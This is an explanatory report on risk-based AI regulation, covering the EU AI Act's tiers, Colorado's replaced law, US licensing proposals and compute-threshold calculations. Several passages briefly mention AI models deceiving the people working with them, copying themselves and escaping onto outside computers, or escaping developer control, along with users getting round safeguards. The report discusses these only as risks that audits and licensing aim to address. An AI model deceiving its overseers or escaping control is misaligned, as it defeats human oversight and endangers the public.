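# Risk-based governance of AI systems: registration, audits and conditional deployment licences

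## What risk-based oversight of AI is

Risk-based oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) imposes greater legal duties on systems that could do more harm. A spam filter might carry no special duties. A system that helps decide who gets a job interview might have to pass tests for discrimination, and a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might need government permission before release. In its full form, developers enter their large models in an official register, independent auditors check systems for bias and severe dangers, and the riskiest systems can be released to the public only under a licence whose conditions depend on what the developer has shown about safety, security and ethics.

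Regulators used risk-based regulation long before they applied it to AI. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces its popularity to Britain in the 1990s, when policymakers wanted to focus limited regulatory effort where it mattered and stop burdening firms that posed little danger. In one of Fry's examples, the European Union's meat rules, farmers and abattoirs share information about possible risks, and animals or carcasses that show signs of a problem are examined further. Fry finds no agreed definition of "risk-based" because practice varies so much, even between EU countries that apply the same meat rules. Fry does, however, adopt a list by the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin of five tasks that any such scheme involves. The regulator has to decide who or what is at risk, set how much risk is tolerable, assess the risk, sort it into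 categories, and tie those categories to institutions and resources. For AI, the categories are risk tiers, which are classes of systems that carry the same duties because a legislator or regulator judges them to pose similar risk. The tiers of the EU's AI Act, for instance, run from banned uses down to uses with no special duties.

These jobs are much harder for some systems than for others, as two invented examples show. One is a hiring tool that scores job applications and passes the highest-scoring applicants on to a recruiter. The company that built it is its developer, and the employer that uses it is its deployer. The other is a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many tasks and that other companies build products on. It has 400 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

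Someone with the records can assess the hiring tool largely by working out what share of the women and what share of the men got through. Counting doesn't work for the worst thing the general-purpose model might do, such as helping in an attack that kills thousands, because there is no series of past cases. Fry argues that some AI technologies pose deep uncertainty of this kind, where neither the probability nor the size of the harm can be calculated, and that calling it "risk" is misleading. That seems right, but a regulator still has to put the model in some tier, and even leaving it alone relies on a guess about the danger. In practice, the tier depends on a proxy for the danger, such as the amount of computation used in training. Fry's second objection, which also applies to the hiring tool, is that deciding whose harm counts is a value judgement and that risk rankings tend to reproduce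 prevailing views about whose interests matter most.

### Before harm and after it

Duties differ in timing as well as in weight. Prior control requires a developer or deployer to run tests, file documents or obtain permission before the system goes into use. Liability applies afterwards, when someone who has suffered harm sues for compensation. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Lindsey Graham gives an example of each. The buyer of a ladder that doesn't work can sue the people who made it, but anyone who wants to build a nuclear power plant must first get a licence from a commission.

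Penalties fall somewhere between the two. A regulator that fines a developer for skipping a required test acts after the breach, but perhaps well before anyone gets hurt. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), the white paper that did most to set out the case for licensing AI models, uses the breach as the dividing point. It contrasts punishing non-compliance after the fact with licensing, which it calls a more anticipatory and preventative approach.

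A society can rely on lawsuits alone for the hiring tool more than one might expect. The harm is serious, but money can compensate for much of it, and the employer's records survive as evidence. But a rejected applicant sees only one rejection, and only someone who holds everyone's results can see the pattern that would reveal discrimination. This is a good reason to require an audit even where courts could handle the rest.

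Lawsuits look much weaker for general-purpose models. Anderljung and colleagues focus on frontier models, which they define as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They give three reasons why these models are difficult to regulate. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go undetected. Developers cannot reliably stop a released model from doing harm, because users find ways round its safeguards. Models also spread, as happened with LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023 and offered to researchers on application. Within a week, people had posted its parameters on several websites. A court that awards damages after such a leak still cannot get the copies back. A company that caused a mass-casualty event might also not have enough money to pay the damages, which makes the threat of being sued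 less of a deterrent.

Prior control has drawbacks, and they affect harmless systems too. Anderljung and colleagues concede that early rules could entrench a poor understanding of the technology, burden research that makes models safer, and strengthen companies already in the market. They would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager's short summary of the white paper, also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, leaves open whether liability could replace regulation in some settings.

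### From registration to monitoring

A register is an official record of models, systems or computing facilities, filed by those responsible for them. An audit is a structured, independent check of a system or organisation against a stated standard. A deployment licence is official permission to release or use a system, and the authority that grants it can attach conditions and withdraw it.

Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model worked under all of these at once. It would first register its identity and the main facts about the model, so the regulator would know that the model exists, who answers for it and which tier it belongs in. Next, an auditor would test the model and examine how the company manages its dangers. Anderljung and colleagues say the outside testers need skill at drawing out a model's hidden abilities, access close to what users will have, and enough time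 and money. Without these, they warn, a shallow audit gives false assurance. The results must also reach the public or a regulator, because an audit that stays in the developer's files cannot inform anyone's decision about release.

That decision is the licence. In the white paper's scheme, the assessed risk determines the terms of deployment, which can range from unrestricted release to no release. In many cases, the developer may release the model only with added safeguards, such as further training that makes it more likely to refuse dangerous requests.

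Monitoring follows, and its findings can return the process to an earlier stage. A model may become more dangerous after passing its tests, even with no change to its parameters, because someone has found a better way to prompt it or has connected it to new tools. The white paper proposes that the developer repeat the risk assessment and update the safeguards when significant new information of this sort emerges. Under a licensing regime, the authority could tighten the licence conditions or withdraw permission.

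A failure early in this chain weakens the later steps. Auditors do not examine unregistered models, and without an audit, the licensing authority must rely on the developer's claims. If there is no standard to audit against, the auditor can give an opinion of the model but cannot say whether it passed or failed.

Under the EU's AI Act, the hiring tool would go through these steps in a different order, which Fry sets out. The developer first puts the finished system through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements for high-risk uses. Once the system has passed, it is registered in an EU database, and the developer then signs a declaration of conformity and may sell it. Public authorities monitor the market, deployers report serious incidents, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

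There is a case for registering frontier models much earlier, before or during training. Thieves can steal a model before its developer releases it, and staff may use it inside the company for months. Anderljung and colleagues therefore consider licences for development as well as deployment, and point to precedents. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before they fly. Under the US Federal Select Agent Program, most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government, follow rules on handling them, carry out security risk assessments and submit to inspections. These requirements apply to research as well as to products on sale.

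### Bias and catastrophe

The hiring tool and the general-purpose model also illustrate two concerns that developed separately. The civil-rights concern is that automated decisions about jobs, credit or policing may treat some groups worse than others. The public-safety concern is that a frontier model may help someone cause mass casualties or may escape its developer's control.

Most researchers have worked on either AI ethics or AI safety. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formation of both fields to the mid-2010s, as AI systems came into practical use. AI ethics focused on fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability, with particular attention to the communities that AI systems affect. AI safety began with alignment, the problem of making a system pursue the goals its makers intend, and with safety in the engineering sense. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying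 AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords to label 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 as safety, ethics or mixed, then mapped who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of the links between co-authors joined people in the same camp, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two camps. These figures probably overstate the divide, because 51% of the authors in the network, which excluded anyone with a single paper, had work that matched keywords from both fields.

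The separation partly reflects a real disagreement. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument", which holds that attention to speculative catastrophes diverts money and talent from people whom AI is harming now. The opposing complaint is that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to build into a model. An oversight system can address both concerns without settling which matters more, but it needs a different audit for each. Comparing selection rates between groups of applicants doesn't test whether a model could help design a pathogen, and the two checks require almost entirely different skills. Both concerns can still apply to one product. If a vendor built the hiring tool on top of the 400-billion-parameter model, the vendor and the employer might owe duties about bias while the model's developer owed duties about catastrophic risk.

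### The proposals of 2023

AI licensing entered mainstream American politics at a Senate hearing in May 2023. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also proposed audits by independent experts and tests that a model must pass before deployment, for example on whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. The psychologist Gary Marcus wanted a review before wide release, like the one American regulators apply to drugs, in which the developer has to argue that the benefits outweigh the harms. He also wanted an agency that could recall systems after release. Senator Lindsey Graham liked the idea of a licence because losing it could put a company out of business.

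The support for licensing was weaker than it sounded. Hendrix's transcript shows that Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono he wanted licensing for much more powerful future systems but saw no need for it for the models available then. In his written evidence, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements", and a duty to register is much less demanding than a duty to obtain permission. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted "different rules for different risks", with the rules attached to uses of AI and bias tests for the riskier ones. Hirono replied that a person can ask the same general-purpose tool for a joke or for help with election fraud. This remains a difficulty for regulation based only on intended use, because it is hard to decide which rules should apply to such a tool.

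The white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, published the same year, gave the licensing idea a fuller structure with three parts. The first is a process for setting safety standards that involves experts, companies and civil society, because in 2023 there was no adequate set of tests for dangerous abilities. The second is a set of registration and reporting requirements that let regulators see what developers are building; audits and whistleblower protection would also help. The third is a means of making developers comply, ranging from voluntary certification through fines to licences. Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation would probably not be enough for frontier models. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Microsoft, which is a reason for some caution about a proposal that would decide who may compete with those companies. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager themselves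 call such suspicion healthy.

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley outlined a law that covered both strands of concern and included nearly all the elements of risk-based oversight. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) describes an independent body that would register and license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit it. In addition to these prior controls, people harmed by AI could sue. The outline is about a page long and does not explain how any of this would work.

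*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a 2023 policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), warned that disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing were no "magic remedy" and urged policymakers to consider whether these measures were feasible before adopting them. Legislators mostly chose the lighter tools. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills on frontier models failed, while more modest ones, which were close to what the companies already did, became law.

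As of December 2026, the EU has enacted its risk tiers, though not all of their duties apply yet. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, and Illinois will also require a yearly audit from 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws. Licensing of frontier models is still only a proposal in the United States. The MONITOR Act, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes as a full licensing regime, is a bill before Congress.

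## Sorting AI systems into risk tiers

A law that puts heavier duties on more dangerous systems has to define those systems in terms a developer can apply before anything goes wrong. Legislators can sort systems by what people use them for, by what they can do in tests, or by the size of the company that builds them. The choice of method strongly affects which tier a hiring tool or a 400-billion-parameter model falls into, and the larger schemes combine methods.

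### The EU's four tiers

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by use. Practices in its top tier are illegal. The original bans Fry lists include social scoring, manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, building facial-recognition databases by scraping images from the internet or security cameras, and inferring emotions in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. High-risk uses, the next tier, are legal but carry extra duties. The third tier only requires openness with the public, and the last covers everything else.

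| Tier | Examples | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, emotion inference at work | No sale or use | 2 February 2025 (two later bans: 2 December 2026) |
| High-risk | Screening job applicants, safety parts of regulated products | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and an assessment before sale | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products |
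| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | Disclosure and labelling | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal | Spam filters | None specific to the tier | None |

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) sets out the rules for the third tier: users must be told that they are dealing with a chatbot, deepfakes must be labelled, and AI-generated content must carry machine-readable marks. A company that ignores these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

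General-purpose models have their own rules alongside the four tiers. Their developers must all keep documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model may pose "systemic risk", a status that depends largely on training compute, its developer must also deal with dangers such as chemical and biological attacks and loss of control.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, added bans on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both bans depend on a system's design as well as its use. A developer breaks the law if the system's purpose is to make such material, or if its design makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer has not built in adequate safeguards. For general-purpose image generators,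 this second test, which has no equivalent in the high-risk tier, partly answers Senator Hirono's 2023 objection that people can use the same tool for harmless or harmful ends.

### How a use becomes high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two routes into the high-risk tier. One is through product-safety law, and applies when the AI is a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs an outside body's approval under EU rules, as many medical devices do.

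The other route, which matters for the hiring tool, is a list called Annex III. It names eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice, and specific uses within each. A stand-alone system is not high-risk if its use is not on the list, however much harm it does. The Commission can change the list only by a formal act, which the European Parliament or the EU's member governments can block.

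The developer's intended purpose for a system determines its tier. Adding a human reviewer does not lower the tier. The European Commission reasons in the draft that a reviewer leaves the purpose unchanged, and that human oversight is already one of the requirements for high-risk systems.

Without exceptions, the list would take in a good deal of harmless office software. Article 6(3) therefore lets a developer exempt a listed system that does any one of four things:

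1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting files into fixed folders.
2. It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
3. It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
4. It prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing documents.

The reason for all four exemptions is that the system doesn't materially influence the decision. But a system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it otherwise fits an exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like someone's reliability or performance at work.

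Developers decide for themselves whether their system is exempt. They must write down their reasons and enter the exempted system in an EU database. National authorities can overrule them, and can fine a developer that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. The Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly, but it also states that no separate assessment of risk takes place. A system that meets one of the four conditions is exempt, even though some risk may remain. Because nobody classifying a system has to estimate how likely it is to hurt anyone, the tiers are quick to apply and fairly predictable.

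### Classifying the hiring tool

The hiring tool's developer would first check the bans. These do not cover scoring written applications, although a version that judged applicants' emotions from video interviews could fall under the ban on inferring emotions at work. The developer would then check Annex III, where point 4(a) covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications and evaluate candidates. The tool is therefore high-risk unless an exemption applies.

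The tool meets none of the conditions for exemption. Its task is not narrowly procedural, because the Commission regards giving someone a score as a value judgement. No person has assessed the applications yet, so there is no finished work to improve and no past decision to check. The tool is not merely preparatory either, because it evaluates each applicant. Even if it met one of the conditions, it would still be high-risk under the profiling rule, because it uses personal data to predict how well someone will do a job. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a nearly identical product, which ranks candidates for recruiters who can override the ranking. Splitting the tool into one module that reads CVs and another that scores them would not help, because the Commission treats modules that jointly influence a decision as one system.

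Some closely related tools are not classed as high-risk. Software that schedules interviews is exempt, as is software that checks a lawyer's bar membership against the official register. A program that helps applicants improve their own CVs falls outside the list. The draft also exempts a system that organises CVs into a database for recruiters to search, but a system that searches CV databases against a recruiter's criteria and returns a shortlist is high-risk. Either could leave the same people without an interview, and developers have good reason to describe their products as the exempt kind. The guidelines will not settle such cases for good, because they are not binding. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

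General-purpose tools expose a bigger gap. An employer might adapt a chatbot built on the 400-billion-parameter model to screen applicants, a use its developer never intended. An employer that turns a general system into a high-risk one can take on the developer's duties, and the original developer must then normally supply documentation and technical access. Under the Omnibus, the original developer is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one. It can therefore avoid the duty by adding a sentence to its terms of use, even though the employer may depend on that documentation and access.

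### The postponement

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. Those for the uses in Annex III were due to apply in August 2026, but the Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028. Companies had been short of guidance. The Commission was due to issue its guidelines by 2 February 2026 but did not publish a draft until 19 May, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

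The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If the hiring tool goes on sale in November 2027 and its developer does not significantly change its design, private employers could keep using it indefinitely without any of the high-risk duties. This rewards developers for launching early and not improving the product, which is an odd incentive for a safety law. Few companies leave their software unchanged for long, so the number of systems that stay exempt will depend largely on what authorities count as a significant change.

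### Colorado's repeal

Colorado went further than delaying its AI law and replaced it before it took effect. The law, passed in 2024, was the first comprehensive AI law in an American state. Like the EU's, it attached extra duties to "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or health care. According to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, the law would have required developers and deployers to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to run risk-management programmes and assess the impact of their systems, and the law would have required reports to the state's attorney general. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill replacing it on 14 May 2026.

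Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the 2024 law, and attempts to amend it failed in both a regular and a special session in 2025. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued, arguing that parts of the law violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. The US Justice Department moved to join the case, and the Trump administration had made the law a main target of its campaign against state AI rules. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, sponsored both the 2024 law and its replacement. In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026), he calls the first one "pretty aggressive" and says he was perhaps a little ahead of his time.

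DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) describes the new law, which starts on 1 January 2027. Deployers must tell people before using an automated system that materially influences a decision about employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. Anyone who gets an adverse result can have an explanation of the system's role and a meaningful review by a human. Developers must give deployers documentation on the system's proper uses, limits and risks. The state's existing discrimination laws also apply to these decisions. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and companies may first get a chance to fix a breach that was neither knowing nor repeated.

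Colorado removed most of the preventive duties attached to "consequential decisions" but hardly changed which decisions count. DLA Piper finds the new definition largely consistent with the old one. Colorado's experience is therefore evidence about how demanding duties can be and still survive politically, but it provides little evidence against sorting AI systems by use.

Rodriguez presents the new law, which passed with broad bipartisan support, as a balance reached after involving more interested groups. EPIC objects that the legislature removed important safety and testing requirements, exempted many of the industries most likely to use such systems, and gave individuals no right to sue under the law. DLA Piper, which advises companies, notes that the law is still broader than California's comparable rules, which cover only systems that substantially replace human decision-making.

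EPIC has the stronger case on the hiring tool. An explanation and a human review can help one applicant whom the tool misjudged, but they would do little to reveal that it turns down women at twice the rate of men. Employers no longer have to do the impact assessment that might have caught this disparity.

### Sorting by capability

Lists of uses don't help much in classifying the 400-billion-parameter model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that some of the most worrying risks, such as a model deceiving the people working with it, originate in training. The model's users can do little to detect or fix these risks. To write such lists, legislators would also have to foresee every important use of a technology whose uses keep multiplying.

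Ball and Ramakrishnan think that sorting by use also overreaches. Under a bill that Texas considered in 2025, an employer that advertised a vacancy on social media, or had a language model draft the job description, might have needed to write an impact assessment. Careful drafting may solve much of this problem. Under the EU's draft guidelines, systems that target job advertisements at particular people are generally high-risk, but advertisements placed only according to a website's content are not, and neither is software that writes a job description from requirements a person has already set.

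The alternative is to sort models by what they can do. A regulator or developer first names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, then designs tests for it and sets a threshold in advance. If a model crosses the threshold, heavier duties apply, such as tighter security, stronger safeguards or a ban on release. These capability tiers match the danger much more closely than a list of uses can. A model's place in the top tier would depend on its weapons test results, not its size.

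The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would write this method into law. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Under the text of 22 July 2026, each large developer would have to publish the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has a capability that could pose such a risk. The developer would also have to test every frontier model against these thresholds and use the results to decide whether to release the model or use it internally. Developers would choose their own thresholds, but a Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for the framework that contains them.

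When the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model starts training, there is nothing to test. The developer can extrapolate from smaller models and test half-trained versions, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model's abilities are hardest to establish during training and may be indeterminate until it ends, or even later. By the time anyone knows the tier, the finished model may already have been stolen or used internally. Any duty that has to apply earlier, such as protecting the model during training, needs a different trigger.

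The result isn't final, either, since a better prompt or a new tool can bring out an ability that the tests missed.

If the law applies only once someone has found a dangerous ability, developers also have an incentive not to look for one. This matters because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, the public relies on the large developers for knowledge of what these models can do. The solution is to require testing from a group of developers chosen on other grounds.

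### Sorting by the size of the developer

The FRONTIER Act sorts AI developers partly by revenue and spending. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model above a compute threshold, and it divides the biggest of these into two classes. A "large frontier developer" has, together with its affiliates, taken in more than $50 million in revenue over the preceding 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Large developers would have to publish a risk framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Very large developers would also be assessed by a licensed verifier. These figures come from the July text of the bill, which has since been revised.

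If the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model has passed the compute threshold with at least one model, and has earned $900 million and spent $6 billion in three years, it is a large developer. If it later earns $6 billion and spends $12 billion over a similar period, it becomes a very large developer, whether or not its models have become more dangerous. A start-up that had raised $8 billion, spent most of it on training and sold almost nothing would be in neither class, however capable its model, because a company has to meet the revenue test as well as the spending test.

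Spending does not in itself make a model dangerous, so regulating by spending needs another justification. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that much of the risk lies in how a company behaves. It might guard a powerful algorithm badly, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, and rules about a model's properties would address neither problem. Two models can also be dangerous together when neither is alone, for example if a capable agent can draw on a weaker model that knows about biological threats. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare frontier developers to banks, where one process failure can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, it makes sense to regulate drugs one product at a time, because a drug that has already shipped rarely becomes more dangerous through something its maker does later.

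Regulating whole companies also has practical advantages. A rule that applies to each new model has to define "new", which is difficult because developers constantly adjust, combine and extend existing models. A company-wide rule can require a developer to report regularly on dangerous capabilities it has discovered in any of its models. Officials without technical training can also follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods, and a high enough spending threshold would exempt start-ups.

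Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition is simpler than the bill's. It covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. It has no revenue test, so it would also cover the start-up with no sales. They say a statute that combines compute and money tests, as the FRONTIER Act does, could be a sensible intermediate step, though it would keep some of the drawbacks of counting compute.

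Companies could try to escape size tiers by splitting themselves up. This looks manageable, since courts and regulators have long dealt with such tricks in banking and company law, and the bill counts affiliates together. The more serious worry is that dangerous abilities will spread to cheaper models. If a model well behind the frontier could help someone build a biological weapon, size tiers would miss many developers of dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to the risks from models behind the frontier, but maintain that the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

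The July text would make this problem harder to fix. It requires the responsible official to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, but lets that official only raise the thresholds. If dangerous models became cheap to build, only Congress could extend the law to their developers.

A developer's size is also a poor guide to the risk of discrimination. The hiring tool's developer might employ thirty people, yet its tool could screen applicants for half the large employers in a country.

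### Whose risks count

Fry objects that risk rankings reproduce prevailing views about whose interests matter. The objection applies to all of these schemes, but Fry directs it mainly at the AI Act. Words like "high" and "minimal" imply that someone has estimated the likelihood and severity of each harm, yet Fry finds no adequate account of how anyone did so. The people who draw up risk categories are influenced by their own experience and can rank harms near the bottom when those harms mostly affect people unlike them. Research finds that experts have biases about risk too. The finished categories look like the product of objective analysis, which makes the choices behind them harder to challenge.

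Fry thinks the Act's tiers overlook some serious harms. One of Fry's examples is an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that disproportionately returned pictures of black women. Another is speech recognition that works badly for some groups, so people have to change how they talk to use it. Fry relies on examples and argument because there was no record of the Act in operation to study.

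The best reply starts from the European Commission's reasons for treating hiring as high-risk. Recruitment is the main way into the labour market, decisions about it affect people's livelihoods, and recruiters have far more power and information than candidates. For systems that assign tasks to workers according to personal traits, the Commission cites the danger of perpetuating discrimination against women, disabled people and people of certain ethnic origins. This risk category was drawn up with existing inequalities in mind, and it puts the heavier duties on the stronger party. Besides, a regulator with limited staff will rank harms whether or not it admits it. People can read a published list and campaign to change it, which they cannot do with an inspector's private priorities.

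That is a good defence of the hiring category, but not of leaving out image search. The search engine makes no decisions about particular people, and its harm is slight each time and spread over many people, so image search is easy to leave off a list of high-risk uses. Article 6(3) also gives Fry some support, because the developer decides whether its own system is exempt and the people it affects have no say.

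Fry suggests that, alongside risk tiers, regulators should check how well their rules work, change them in response, and include the people most affected in the discussion. The AI Act leaves some room for this, since the Commission can propose additions to Annex III, and Parliament and the member governments then have three months to object.

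## Measuring training compute and registering models

The AI Act and the FRONTIER Act both sort general-purpose models by training compute, which the developer has to calculate. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Laws count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Legal duties begin when a model's total passes a compute threshold. In the EU, the first duty is to tell the authorities about the model.

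### Two ways to count

A developer can calculate training compute from the model or from the chips. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for the first method:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 reflects what happens to each token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition). The training software then works back through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, and that takes about four more. For the invented model, with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

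6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The second method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, their running time and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they reach in practice. Suppose the developer used 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, for 50 days (4.32 million seconds) at 40% utilisation:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (4.32 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

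The two results differ by about 4%. The European Commission accepts either method if, in the developer's best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30%. The invented model closely resembles a real one, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that model's training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The short formula works for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on each token. If the invented model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters on each token, its training compute would fall to about 3.6 × 10²⁴, a tenth of the first figure. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to training compute. In the Commission's worked examples, a model with 600 million parameters took more compute to train than one with 3.8 billion, because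 its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens.

### What goes into the total

The Commission generally wants developers to count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private training text. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. If the developer merges older models into the new one, or starts from an older model's parameters, the compute used to train the older models also counts. Compute used for safety tests and failed experiments does not.

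Later training counts as well. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the Commission's draft and final positions, explains that any further training by the original developer, before or after release, is part of the same model rather than creating a new one. Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. For the invented model, a third is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and very few companies will ever use that much to adapt someone else's model.

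### Over one threshold and under the other

The EU threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and the invented model used more than three times that. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in 2025, but the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the same figure. (The text prints it as "10✖26", which literally means 260.) The invented model used little more than a third of 10²⁶ FLOP, so when its first training run ends, the EU presumes that it poses systemic risk, but the American bill does not count it as a frontier model.

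Further training can push the model over the threshold, because the July text adds the compute from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other substantial modifications to that of the original run. If the developer spends another 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total reaches 1.06 × 10²⁶. That would be an unusually large amount of later training by the standards of early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention by devoting about 20% of the compute for its R1 model to this stage. With an error margin of 30%, the true total could be anywhere between 0.74 and 1.38 × 10²⁶, so an honest developer might not know whether the law applied.

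The Commerce Department official could only raise the compute threshold, as with the bill's size thresholds. The official would review the compute threshold at least every two years and take account of improvements in algorithms. This is strange, because better algorithms let developers reach the same abilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

### How many models the thresholds catch

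Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has 33 entries, the newest from mid-2025, so the total by December 2026 must be higher. Two have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate for xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) is fairly solid, while the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10²⁶) is speculative. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models also exceed 10²⁵ FLOP. Many developers do not disclose the information needed to calculate training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it for some models from their test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2.

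The number of models above compute thresholds is likely to grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 (plausible range 10 to 80) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects 103 to 306 models above the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028.

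*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, advised raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶, mainly because a regulator with a small staff cannot examine 300 models closely. The study sought to focus on the ten to twenty most advanced models and argued that the current threshold included older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. If Epoch AI's central projection is right, more than twenty models will soon exceed even 10²⁶. The study also suggests a threshold that changes as the technology advances, for example one set at a tenth of the largest known training run. With Grok-3 as the largest, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10²⁵, and the invented model would fall below it.

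Whether that is acceptable depends on what the threshold is for. If the regulator mainly wants to see new abilities early, the threshold should rise with the compute used to train frontier models. If it wants to cover every model that could, for example, help a novice with a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. Erben and colleagues leave this choice to policymakers. The July text allows the threshold only to be raised, which suits the first aim but not the second.

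### Compute as a stand-in for danger

Compute became the usual measure because language models trained with more of it are consistently better at predicting the next token, as in a data set of 231 models that Erben and colleagues cite. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, and outsiders can check it without seeing the model. Because using more compute costs more, a compute threshold spares small companies.

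Predicting text isn't dangerous in itself. Catastrophic risk often depends on whether a model can do specific tasks, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a power grid. Erben and colleagues find that compute gives some indication of a model's average score over many tasks but doesn't reliably predict its score on any single one.

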